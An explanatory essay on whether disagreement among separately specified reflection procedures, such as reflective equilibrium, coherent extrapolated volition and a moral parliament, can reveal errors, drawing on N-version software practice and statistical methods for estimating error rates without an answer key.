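# Disagreement between separately specified reflection procedures as a sign of error

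## Reflection procedures and the proposal to check them against each other

A reflection procedure is a specified way of working out what a person, or humanity as a whole, would value after learning more and thinking for longer. It takes people's actual values and beliefs as input and gives considered values, or verdicts on particular questions, as output. Moral philosophers use such procedures to separate judgments worth relying on from passing reactions. Some artificial intelligence researchers want to make the output of such a procedure the goal of a powerful AI system, since nobody can write out a full list of what people care about. This approach is called indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

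In either use, the output could be wrong with no obvious way to find out. One proposed remedy is to have several people or teams write procedures separately, run the same questions through each procedure, and treat disagreement as a sign that at least one has gone wrong.

### What a procedure has to settle

A procedure's specification is the written description that defines it. It must state whose values the procedure uses, which could be one person's, those of everyone alive, or perhaps those of animals or the dead. It must also state what the idealization improves, which could be a person's information, time to think, self-control or intelligence. Because values conflict both within and between people, the specification needs a rule for settling conflicts. It also needs a stopping rule and a form of output, such as a yes or no, a set of principles, or a number that scores a possible future.

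Each of these choices matters. A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a website of technical explanations, lists competing ways to decide whose values to include. They include giving equal weight to everyone alive, weighting people by their present influence, and giving equal weight to every human who has ever lived. The commenter finds no option natural enough to settle the question.

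The most widely used procedure is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls set out for moral and political philosophy in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person begins with considered judgments, those made when the person is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for general principles that fit and explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment clash, the person may revise either, and the process ends when the two agree. In the narrow version, the initial judgments change little. The wide version, which nobody can complete in its pure form, requires the person to consider every principle that might plausibly fit, the arguments for each, and relevant theories from outside ethics, and it allows any judgment to change.

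Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts for humanity as a whole on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred had known this, he would have asked for box B. Agreement depends on how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference in 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one in 60%. Where wishes don't agree, the AI should leave the matter open, and it may find that humanity wants nothing in this sense.

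In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) aimed for precision but did not think the formalization solved the problem of controlling AI. Christiano claimed only that an AI pursuing it would not obviously bring about something terrible. Comments on *formalizing value extrapolation*, a forum post about the proposal, outline how it works. The definition uses brain-scan data to pick out a model of a human mind, then places that mind in a hypothetical setting with unlimited computing power. The simulated person can build a pleasant place to work and fill it with colleagues, including copies of the same person. The process eventually produces a number, which serves as the AI's measure of success. The AI does not need to run this process, only to reason about what the result would be.

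A fourth family of procedures relies on deliberation among many participants. Copies of one person might argue for a thousand years and then vote, or delegates for different ethical theories might bargain in a moral parliament. In the version that Arbital credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a theory's delegates can use much of their limited influence on one decision if it matters greatly under that theory.

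Should humanity create a very large population whose lives are barely happy, or a much smaller one with excellent lives? Suppose the choice is between a trillion people at a welfare of 1 each and ten billion people at 80 each. Total welfare is 1,000 billion in the first case and 800 billion in the second, so anyone who thinks only total welfare matters has to prefer the trillion. Many people find this hard to accept, and philosophers call it the repugnant conclusion.

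Suppose three teams each write a procedure for finding how a particular person would answer a yes-or-no question after reflection. Procedure A brings the person's judgments and principles into wide reflective equilibrium. Procedure B has a hundred copies of the person deliberate for a thousand years and takes a majority vote. Procedure C convenes a moral parliament in which each ethical theory gets seats in proportion to the person's current credence in it. A and B return yes, and C returns no.

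### The missing answer key

One can test whether an extrapolation of Fred's wishes got the location of the diamond right by opening the boxes. One can check a clock in a similar way. It may be badly designed or badly wound, but there is a fact about what time it is, and there are other ways to find it out.

We have no independent answer to the population question against which to check A, B and C. A moral realist, who holds that some answers are correct whatever anyone thinks, will say that the question has a right answer. But the realist still has to look for it by thinking about ethics, which is the activity that the procedure was supposed to improve.

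According to idealizing subjectivism, something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would have a certain attitude towards it, such as desire or endorsement, after a process of idealization. The "because" distinguishes this view from realism. A realist can agree that an ideally informed person would favour what is good, but on the ground that such a person would notice its goodness. For the subjectivist, the favouring makes the thing good. The right procedure therefore cannot be wrong about what is valuable for a person, because its output determines what is valuable for them.

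Subjectivists can recognise faults in a reflection procedure, meaning defects in its design or execution that can make its output wrong. An execution fault means that the procedure did not run as specified. A design fault means that the procedure was the wrong idealization, so its output has no authority over the person. It is hard to tell which procedures have such faults.

The comments on *formalizing value extrapolation* describe several possible distortions. One participant says that a person locked up for life to answer a moral question might grow resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite. Another worries that someone with unlimited computing power would drift into simulated pleasures and never get to the question. The proposal's defender concedes that people who discovered they were in a hypothetical situation might change their view of how much people in hypotheticals matter.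 That change could easily affect their answer about whether to bring a trillion possible people into existence. It is unclear whether the change would count as a distortion or an insight, and a bare "yes" gives no clue that it happened.

Design faults can be just as hard to notice. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to the moral parliament. In the original proposal, if bargaining fails, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of the delegates want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. For the other delegates, the expected value of failed bargaining is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore give the 1% every resource in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. The rule looks fair, and nothing about the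 resulting bargain would show that a bad rule produced it.

An alternative is to have someone read the output and object if it looks wrong. Yudkowsky considers a version of this called a Last Judge, a person who inspects the predicted outcome and decides only whether to go ahead or stop. Such a judge would probably catch a gross malfunction, but moral progress also shocks people who see it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If A's "yes" to the trillion barely happy lives appals a reader, A may have made an error, or the reader may be recoiling from moral progress as those abolitionists would have.

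### Why self-endorsement is a weak test

Testing a procedure by asking the person who emerges from it whether it was a good one also fails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why when he asks how an idealizing subjectivist could ever pick out the right idealization.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a reflection procedure. The first is to find one with a special claim to authority whatever the person's own attitudes, and full information is the best candidate. Full information would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes, but it would not settle how much weight a simple principle deserves against a persistent intuition, which someone torn over the population question needs to know. The second way is to use whichever procedure the person now favours. But people are often as divided about how to reflect as about what to value. This approach also implies that their present opinions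 about reflection are the one thing they cannot be wrong about.

The third way is to use the procedure that the person would favour after idealization. This is circular as it stands, because idealization itself requires a procedure. One could break the circle by accepting any procedure approved by the people who have gone through it, but Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass. If a procedure leaves someone with certain values, that person has an excellent reason to be glad of it, since it led them to pursue what they now think is worth pursuing. This is true of nearly any values and nearly any procedure, including brainwashing.

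One of Carlsmith's cases is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may well call it brainwashing, but will call it a revelation after reading it. In the population example, a person who comes out of A convinced that total happiness is what matters will believe that A revealed the truth, and a person who accepts C's "no" will believe the same of C. Both people are sincere, but if there is a single right answer, at most one of them can be right.

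Approval from the people who went through a procedure is weak evidence that it is sound. By the ordinary standard, a procedure is sound if it neither manipulated the person nor drove them to breakdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of sound procedures and 95% of faulty ones would win the approval of those who went through them. Someone who thought a procedure was 50% likely to be sound, and then learned that it had won approval, should raise that probability to about 51%.

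Disapproval is stronger evidence than approval. On the same figures, a faulty procedure is five times as likely as a sound one to leave people regretting it, so regret would raise the probability of a fault from 50% to about 83%. Asking people whether they regret the procedure is therefore useful, even though they rarely will.

### The cross-check

What self-endorsement lacks is a second opinion that the procedure under test did not produce. A cross-check tries to supply one by running two or more procedures on the same questions and comparing their outputs. Software engineers do something similar in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs for the same task and a comparison of the results exposes bugs. For reflection procedures the steps would be these:

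1. People or teams who do not communicate about the design each write a specification.
2. They run all the procedures on the same questions, starting from the same person's or population's values, and run each procedure more than once.
3. They compare the outputs. A divergence is a difference between two procedures larger than the difference between repeated runs of one of them.
4. They interpret the result, asking whether a divergence points to a fault, and how much reassurance agreement gives.
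5. They respond, by looking for the fault, revising a specification, running more procedures, or holding off from acting on the output.

The repeated runs in the second step matter because the same procedure can give different answers on different runs. If B's hundred copies vote yes on Monday's run and no on Tuesday's, we can't use C's "no" to learn how B and C differ.

Nobody can carry out these steps with the full procedures. Coherent extrapolated volition needs some model of everyone alive, Christiano's formalization assumes unlimited computing power, and wide reflective equilibrium has no practical stopping point. A real cross-check would compare approximations, such as simplified models or people deliberating for days instead of the centuries specified, and these can introduce faults of their own.

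Suppose C keeps disagreeing with A and B over repeated runs. C may have a fault, perhaps a bargaining rule like the one Cederborg criticised. A and B may share a fault, since both give the person's reasoning a lot of time to follow an attractive principle far from where it started. The three teams may have asked slightly different questions, if C's delegates took "create" to mean creating these people in addition to the smaller population rather than in its place. It is also possible that nothing has gone wrong and the person's values do not determine an answer. The two-against-one split does not show which explanation is right, but it does show that there is something to explain, which neither A's output nor the approval of A's graduates could have shown.

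### Where the idea comes from

Yudkowsky's paper, Arbital's page and Carlsmith's work each contain only part of the cross-check.

Yudkowsky comes close to this proposal when discussing what to do if humanity's extrapolated wishes don't agree. He considers it acceptable, though dangerous, to try more than one plausible definition of what people "want". He would keep the search small, varying how far to extrapolate and choosing between two orders of evaluation, and would have a Last Judge look at the answer. But this is a search for one definition that gives a coherent result. If the first attempt succeeds, nobody runs the second, so no disagreement between them can be found. Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky imagines the extrapolation surveying the range of possible starting procedures to see whether one stands out as best. If several stable endpoints remain, each best by its own criterion,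 he is not concerned, provided that people end up somewhere good to live. A proponent of the cross-check would want to know why the endpoints differed.

Arbital's page comes closer to treating an odd result as a sign of error. If an extrapolation finds no agreement even on the wish not to be destroyed by a rogue machine, someone has probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate. The page also describes using one extrapolation to check another. The programmers extrapolate the wishes of everyone on Earth, then separately those of the people who contributed to the project, and the second result serves as a yes-or-no vote on the first. A "no" leads to a fallback that leaves out people who would disregard others if they had unchecked power. A second "no" shuts the system down. This check guards against the danger that most of humanity might turn out to be selfish, but it is a weak test of the method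 because the same method produces both extrapolations and a flaw in it would probably affect both.

The page also warns that a project that tried a dozen definitions until one passed would probably end up with the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Teams cross-checking A, B and C would run the same risk if they kept revising them until they agreed.

The closest idea in the literature on reflective equilibrium is Norman Daniels's independence constraint. Under this constraint, a theory used to support a moral principle must rest at least partly on different judgments from the principle itself. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the theory adds no new support. Daniels applied this to arguments within one person's equilibrium, but the cross-check needs a similar constraint between procedures.

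Carlsmith suggests that a subjectivist who has difficulty singling out one correct idealization can hope that a very wide variety of procedures would reach roughly similar conclusions if they ran for long enough. Carlsmith offers this as a possibility and does not argue that it is true. If it is true, a fault is a natural explanation for a procedure ending up far from the others. But if sound procedures often end up far apart, C's "no" is much weaker evidence that anyone made a mistake.

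## Specifying procedures separately and making their outputs comparable

Comparing the outputs of A, B and C cannot expose a fault in something they all share, because it affects all three. How much we can learn from C's "no" therefore depends on how separate the procedures are. In 1834 the science writer Dionysius Lardner proposed checking a calculation by giving it to several separate "computers", then a word for people who did arithmetic for a living. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes Lardner as adding that the check is more decisive if the computers use different methods.

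### Four levels of separateness

The least separate arrangement is to run one specification several times. Repetition shows how much the outcome depends on chance and can expose a run that broke down. It cannot expose a bad idea in the specification, because every run repeats it. Similarly, running two copies of a program guards against a broken chip but not against bugs, because both copies contain the same ones.

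Separate teams can instead implement the same specification. This exposes slips and misreadings, since two teams may not make the same ones, but it leaves faults in the specification itself. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes an experiment in which three teams programmed a reactor shutdown system from one specification. Only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that survived testing did.

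To expose faults like these, separate teams can write the specifications too, working from a common brief. The brief states what a procedure is for, such as "find how this person would answer yes-or-no questions after reflection". In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson describe two software projects that used more than one specification but differed greatly in how separate those specifications were.

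*Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation* (Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues, 1981) describes a pilot program with the typical features of safety software for nuclear power plants. The team developed two specifications for it independently of each other, in a formal language, and compared them by symbolic execution, which means working through a specification with symbols in place of numbers so that one comparison covers many inputs. Knight and Leveson explain that this let the team find and repair specification faults before anyone wrote the programs.

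The other project, by Kelly and Avizienis, had specifications in three languages: a formal algebraic one, a semi-formal one and English. But the same person wrote all three, so Knight and Leveson call their independence "syntactic only". Translating a vague English sentence into algebra may force an author to notice that it is vague, but an author who has misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it in all three languages. A philosopher who wrote out procedure A as an essay, a flowchart and a set of logical formulas would have the same problem.

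Philosophers have already specified the informal idea of reflective equilibrium in several ways. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists a 2021 model by Beisbart that combines classical logic with optimization, a later one by Dellsén with random elements, and simulations by other researchers that use either formal logic or simple classifiers. However, these researchers were free to read each other's work.

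A shared brief can contain faults. Bishop recounts a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland built another reactor protection system. When the teams ran their programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one program, and two appeared in two. Comparison could expose the five because the teams had filled those gaps differently.

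The most separate arrangement gives each team a different brief. Nuclear engineers similarly build one shutdown system that responds to temperature and another that responds to pressure. For reflection procedures, one team might look for what the person would want after learning more, and another for the choice that the person could best justify to everyone affected. The first brief is based on the assumption that learning more improves people's values. If that assumption is wrong, only a procedure with a different brief is likely to reveal it. The drawback is that the two procedures might disagree because the teams were answering different questions.

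This drawback already applies to A, B and C. Bishop thinks the risk that separate specifications won't be equivalent is a reason not to use them routinely. Ramamoorthy's two specifications were meant to describe the same program, so a difference between them had to be a mistake. But A, B and C are different idealizations by design, and no one expects them to be equivalent. Most of the software evidence also comes from a lower level of separateness, since every team had the same specification in seven of the nine experiments Bishop tabulates.

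### Separate development and failure independence

Procedures are separately developed if the people who write them don't communicate about the design. They have failure independence if one procedure being wrong about a question doesn't change the chance that another is wrong about it. Separate development doesn't guarantee failure independence.

Suppose two teams never meet, and each gets 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrong. If half the questions are hard, each team is wrong on 21% of all questions. If their failures were independent overall, both would be wrong on 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4.4% of questions. But they are both wrong on 0.04% of the easy questions and 16% of the hard ones, which averages to about 8%. If one team gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard, so the chance that the other team is also wrong rises from 21% to 38%.

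Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, describe the steps between the two properties. A manager decides to keep the teams apart or to make them use different methods. This makes the development processes different, which may make the programs different, which may make them fail on different inputs. The effect can weaken at any step. Failures can even coincide less often than chance predicts, if what is hard for one team is easy for the other, but there is no practical way to tell how far a pair of programs is from failing independently without extensive testing. Even the temperature and pressure systems can't be assumed to fail independently, because the same emergency might be difficult for both. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would predict.

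One team's mistakes can still reach another when the teams work separately. Avizienis calls the ways this happens "fault leaks", and they include casual conversations, shared flaws in training and use of the same faulty compiler. Avizienis's remedy is to forbid direct contact between teams. A coordinating team answers all questions in writing, either to the team that asked or to all teams, and keeps the messages. If two programs later turn out to have related faults, someone can search the messages for a leak.

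For reflection procedures, the shared influence that is hardest to remove would probably be the teams' training. Three moral philosophers who have never met may all have learned about the repugnant conclusion from the same book and think of it as a puzzle about adding up welfare. A simulation of the person would be like the shared compiler. If all three teams use one simulation that makes the person more patient than they really are, isolating the teams won't keep that error out of their results.

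### The three procedures written out

Suppose the teams behind A, B and C receive the same brief, the same week of interviews with the person and the same simulation of the person's mind. Working separately, the teams write these specifications:

| | A: wide reflective equilibrium | B: deliberating copies | C: moral parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The person's considered judgments and principles | A hundred copies of the person | The person's present credence in each ethical theory |
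| What improves | Knowledge of rival principles and the arguments for them | Information, time and discussion | Nothing about the person; delegates work out what each theory favours |
| Settling conflicts | Revise whichever judgment or principle the person trusts less | Majority vote | Bargaining, then a vote among 100 delegates |
| Stopping rule | A full review leads to no more revisions | A thousand years pass | The session ends |
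| Output | A verdict and supporting principles | A verdict and a vote count | A verdict and any bargain struck |

In A and B, the person's opinion of an ethical theory can change a great deal. Someone who starts with 30% credence in the view that only total welfare matters may end up certain of it. In C, that view holds 30 of the 100 seats throughout, so its delegates can win the population question only by persuading or trading with others. Anyone who compared the specifications before the first run could predict that C would resist an attractive principle more than A and B.

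The procedures also share source material and assumptions. All three rely on the same interviews, so if the person was grieving that week, they all begin from judgments the person might not make a month later. They also all assume that welfare can be measured on a single scale, that the question has a yes-or-no answer, and that the person's present views are the right place to start. If any of these assumptions is wrong, A, B and C could all be wrong.

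### What there is to compare

Yes-or-no verdicts are the easiest outputs to compare. If the procedures rank several options instead, one can count the pairs of options they order differently. Five options make ten pairs, so two rankings that differ only in the order of the top two options disagree on one pair in ten.

Christiano's formalization returns a number for each possible future, and comparing such numbers directly can mislead. Two procedures might give different numbers to every future and still recommend the same choice every time, just as the warmer of two days is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Comparing only rankings can also mislead, because procedures can rank futures identically but recommend different choices. Suppose two procedures both prefer the small, very happy population to the large, barely happy one, and prefer either to an empty world. The first scores these futures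 100, 50 and 0, and the second scores them 100, 90 and 0. The choice is between the large population for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the small population and a 30% chance of an empty world. The gamble has an expected score of 70 under both procedures, so the first recommends the gamble over the large population, which it scores at 50, while the second recommends the large population, which it scores at 90.

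Some outputs might be impossible for a human reader to compare. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The patterns compute something the present Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, offers an analogy with abstract jazz, and thinks the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". He says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

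Suppose a second procedure produces another galaxy Joe, who wants slow currents in a sea of liquid metal. The present Joe can't tell whether the two galaxy Joes want the same thing in different forms. He could ask each to choose between the lights and the puppies, which would at least give him two comparable verdicts. He could also ask each to evaluate the other's ideal world. If each thought the other's world nearly as good as his own, the difference would matter less than it seemed to. But the present Joe would have to trust that they had understood each other, because he could not check.

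### A common list of questions

Procedures can be compared only if they answer the same questions, so someone has to write a common list, which makes the procedures less separate. Knight and Leveson point out that separate programs need coordination to supply comparable data, especially if the comparison includes intermediate results. Avizienis proposes that the specification set in advance the points at which to compare programs and the differences to ignore, such as small numerical variations or extra spaces in text. For reflection procedures, a badly worded question on the common list could mislead every team in the same way.

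As a precaution, each team can list the ambiguities it finds in the questions before running its procedure. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of how to check software written by AI agents, gives some support for this. The researchers deliberately left five points open in the description of a document service. In two versions of the checking process, agents that began from the description alone often noticed an open point. For example, they asked whether an empty identifier was valid in three of five runs of one version and all five runs of the other, while agents in three other versions never asked. No agent in any version asked whether the service should have an administrator role, so even a careful search can miss an ambiguity.

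The questions should also allow for more than one right answer. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has two solutions, 2 and 3. Two correct programs may return different solutions if each returns only one, but they will agree if both return all the solutions. Similarly, a question about which charity to support should let a procedure return every charity it rates as acceptable. Otherwise, two procedures that both rate malaria and tuberculosis charities as equally good might return different ones and seem to disagree.

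The comparison can also go wrong. In one case from *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the checking agent reported errors in a program, and the agent that built the program traced them to the checker's tests, which had run without the inputs they needed. Someone who finds that C disagrees with A and B should check that the delegates' answer was recorded correctly before looking for a fault in the parliament.

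### Verdicts, reasons and fineness of detail

Two procedures can reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons. Suppose A's verdict on the trillion barely happy people is yes because their total welfare is higher, while most of B's copies say yes because they think more people should get a chance to live, whatever the total. If the welfare of the ten billion rises from 80 to 120 each, their total becomes 1,200 billion, more than the trillion people's 1,000 billion. A's verdict then changes to no while B's stays yes, revealing a disagreement that did not show up in their answers to the original question.

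Bishop calls a related effect in software "error masking". Suppose a reactor should shut down if any of several conditions holds. A program that gets one condition wrong will still shut the reactor down correctly whenever another condition holds. Moral verdicts can hide mistakes in the same way. Suppose two procedures reject a medical trial if it lacks proper consent or does more harm than good. Both will reject a plainly harmful trial, even if one of them uses a badly mistaken standard of consent. Their verdicts would differ on a harmless trial with doubtful consent.

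Comparing reasons as well as verdicts would therefore help, but reasons are harder to compare. A produces principles, while C may produce a bargain that no delegate fully believes in. Two sets of principles may also express the same idea in different words. An alternative is to ask more questions, chosen so that different reasons lead to different verdicts, as changing 80 to 120 does.

Comparing outputs in more detail will reveal more disagreement. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, each program processed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. That decision was the only true output, but the researchers also compared 240 intermediate results and recorded a failure if any of the 241 was wrong. Suppose each of 241 results independently had a 0.1% chance of differing between two programs. The programs would differ on the launch decision in 0.1% of cases, but on at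 least one result in about 21% of cases. These figures measure different things, so neither is the true rate of disagreement.

If A and B rate the trillion barely happy lives at 71 and 64 out of 100, they agree that the score is above 50 but disagree about the number. That difference may not matter for a yes-or-no decision, but it would if the scores determined how to divide a budget. The teams should decide how finely to compare the outputs before they see the results, or someone could choose a coarse comparison to hide a disagreement.

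### The noise floor

Even at a fixed level of detail, some disagreement comes from chance. A procedure's noise floor is the rate at which repeated runs of it disagree with each other. A difference between two procedures counts as a divergence only if it is larger than the noise floor.

Suppose procedures A, B and C are each run 100 times, and A returns yes in 90 runs, B in 84 and C in 12. If a procedure returns yes with probability p, two of its runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for A, 27% for B and 21% for C. If another procedure returns yes with probability q, a run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For A and B this is 23%, less than the 27% for two runs of B, so their difference does not count as a divergence. For A and C it is 80%, far above the 18% for two runs of A and the 21% for two runs of C.

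The disagreement between two procedures exceeds the average of their noise floors by exactly (p − q)². For A and B the excess is 0.06², or 0.4 percentage points, and for A and C it is 0.78², or about 61 points. Small differences in how often procedures return yes are therefore hard to detect from single runs. With 10,000 runs of each, one could be confident that A returns yes slightly more often than B, but a run of A and a run of B would still disagree less often than two runs of B.

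The repeated runs have to vary whatever the specification leaves open. Carlsmith suggests that the kind of moral parliament a person would set up might depend on the weather, breakfast or the order in which they had read certain books. If every run of A presents the arguments in the same order, A may seem consistent even though a different order would have changed its answer. A procedure with no random steps would have a noise floor of zero, so any difference from another procedure would count as divergence. A fairer test would interview the person again on another day and run the procedure on the new answers.

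Experimenters sometimes don't run each procedure more than once to see how much its own outputs vary. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial test. But each combination produced only one program, so, as the researchers acknowledge, they measured variation between combinations but not within a single one. Their results therefore can't show whether two agents differ more from each other than one agent differs from itself when run again.

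### Disagreement near a threshold

Disagreement can still have causes other than error after the noise floor has been measured. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, identified one that affects even programs without faults. Computers round numbers, so two correct programs may get slightly different results if they do a calculation in a different order. The difference is usually harmless, but if the specification requires each program to compare its result with a threshold, the results may fall on opposite sides and the programs may then behave completely differently.

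Suppose a specification calls for arithmetic to three significant figures and an alarm whenever the sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4 is more than 100. One program adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100. It does the same with the second 0.4, so it raises no alarm. Another program adds the two small numbers first, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101, so it raises the alarm. Both programs follow the specification, which doesn't fix the order of addition.

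People who read arguments can behave the same way. Suppose someone meets two small objections to a moral principle a month apart. Each seems too minor to justify giving up the principle, so the person sets it aside. If the person had met both objections on the same afternoon, the two together might have been enough to change their mind. If A's specification doesn't fix the order of reading, two teams could both implement A correctly and get opposite verdicts.

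Additional thresholds can increase the disagreement. In an example from the textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, three programs each compare a result with a constant, and one takes a different branch from the other two. Those two then split at a second comparison. The programs end up with three different answers, so there is no majority, even though each answer may be acceptable.

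Treating numbers as equal when they are close enough only moves the threshold at which programs disagree. If programs treat anything up to 100.5 as equal to 100, two programs with results of 100.49 and 100.51 will disagree about whether their result equals 100. No useful rule for rounding each result separately can guarantee that close results get the same value. The rule would have to give 1 and 2 the same rounded value because they are close, then 2 and 3, and so on until every number had the same value.

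In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, some separately written programs appeared to fail when they had only done the calculations in a different order. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers a function for comparing numbers with limited precision. Ron and colleagues gave their AI agents the same kind of function, but it caused some disagreements itself. One condition tested the angle formed by three points. The reference program compared the angle inside the corner with a value just below 180 degrees, while some of the agents' programs compared the angle outside it with a value just above 180 degrees. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the function's tolerance depended on the size of the numbers, so the programs gave different answers near the threshold.

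The textbook chapter describes a workaround by Brilliant and colleagues in which each program signals when a comparison was too close to trust, and the system leaves that program's answer out of the vote. Reflection procedures could similarly report how close they came to the opposite verdict. If A reports that one additional modest objection would have changed its "yes" to "no", its disagreement with C is weaker evidence of a fault. Excluding close calls, however, leaves fewer answers to compare. If A and B are both excluded, there is nothing to check C against.

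How long the disagreement lasts depends on whether the programs recheck their results. An aircraft's programs may briefly disagree about whether it is high enough to change flight mode, but they will agree again after more height readings. If one program marks a sensor as failed and permanently ignores it, however, while another narrowly passes the same sensor and keeps using it, the two may disagree indefinitely even though neither has a fault.

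A reflection procedure can discard an intuition in much the same way. Suppose A's specification requires the person to drop any judgment they are less than 50% confident in. In one implementation, the person ends up 50.3% confident that the trillion barely happy lives would be worse, and keeps the judgment. In another, they end up 49.8% confident, drop the judgment, conclude that intuitions about large numbers are unreliable, and stop consulting them. This half-point difference may eventually lead the two implementations to disagree about population, risk and how much to sacrifice for future generations. Some of these differences might disappear if the specification had the person return to discarded judgments from time to time.

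## What a rate of disagreement implies about error

Suppose A and C still disagree on 18% of a long list of yes-or-no questions after their teams have dealt with ambiguous wording, noise and close calls. If we assume for now that every question has one right answer, we can use that figure to calculate a minimum for how often the procedures are wrong. Some moral questions may have no single right answer, but the assumption makes the arithmetic clearer.

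### Two procedures

Two procedures disagree on a yes-or-no question when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer and agree. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, meaning the share of questions each gets wrong, and let e₁₂ be the share that both get wrong. The first procedure alone is wrong on e₁ − e₁₂ of the questions and the second alone on e₂ − e₁₂, so their disagreement rate is

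d = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

Since e₁₂ can't be negative, the two error rates add up to at least d, so at least one of them must be d/2 or more. If A and C disagree on 18% of the questions, at least one of them has an error rate of 9% or more, though we can't tell which from this rate alone. The error rates also differ by at most d. If C were wrong on 30% of the questions, A's error rate would be between 12% and 48%.

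The rate of disagreement sets no similar upper limit on error. Suppose both procedures are wrong on 10% of the questions. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on 1% and they disagree on 18%. If instead both are wrong on 8%, they disagree on only 4%. Someone who saw that 4% and assumed equal error rates and independent failures would estimate that each procedure was wrong about 2% of the time, a fifth of the true rate. As Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, disagreement proves that two experts can't both have perfect scores, but complete agreement is compatible with any score from perfect to zero.

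The noise floor also implies a minimum error rate. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) trained the same learning algorithm on separate halves of a set of examples and measured how often the two classifiers disagreed. They proved that if the disagreement rate is d, the average error rate is at least (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, which is 10% when d is 18%. The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of a reflection procedure. In the earlier example, A returned yes in 90 of 100 runs, so two runs picked at random disagree 18% of the time. Whichever answer is right, at least 10% of the runs were wrong. But an algorithm that gives the same answer to every question has a noise floor of zero, however many it gets wrong.

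The disagreement rate is sometimes a good estimate of the error rate. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, trained a neural network twice on the same data with different random seeds. The two versions' disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice their error rate, but it was very close to their error rate, which by the formula means that about half of each version's errors were shared. But they knew this only because they had the answers to the test. Without an answer key, we can't tell whether A and C share half of their errors or nearly all of them.

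### A third procedure

With three procedures whose failures are independent, one can calculate every error rate without knowing a single right answer. Independence means that e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂. If a₁₂ is the agreement rate of the first two procedures, which is 1 − d, the formula for disagreement can be rearranged as

(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2a₁₂ − 1

A procedure with error rate e has a margin of 1 − 2e, the share of questions it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. Three procedures form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown margins.

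If A and B agree on 82% of the questions, and C agrees with each of them on 66%, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.64 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.32 for B and C. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of A's margin. This is 0.64 × 0.32 ÷ 0.32 = 0.64, so A's margin is 0.8 and its error rate is 10%. B's error rate is also 10%. For C, 0.32 × 0.32 ÷ 0.64 = 0.16, which gives a margin of 0.4 and an error rate of 30%.

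The calculation has a second solution, because a square also has a negative root. Error rates of 90%, 90% and 70% would produce the same agreement rates as 10%, 10% and 30%, since reversing every answer doesn't change who agrees with whom. The calculation must therefore also assume that each procedure is right more often than not. That is usually safe for a classifier trained to recognise rivers, but less safe for reflection procedures, which might all make people worse at answering some kinds of moral question, as Carlsmith's novel does to its readers.

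Statisticians first worked on this problem in medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. The algorithm starts with a guess at the right answers, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, and uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates converge.

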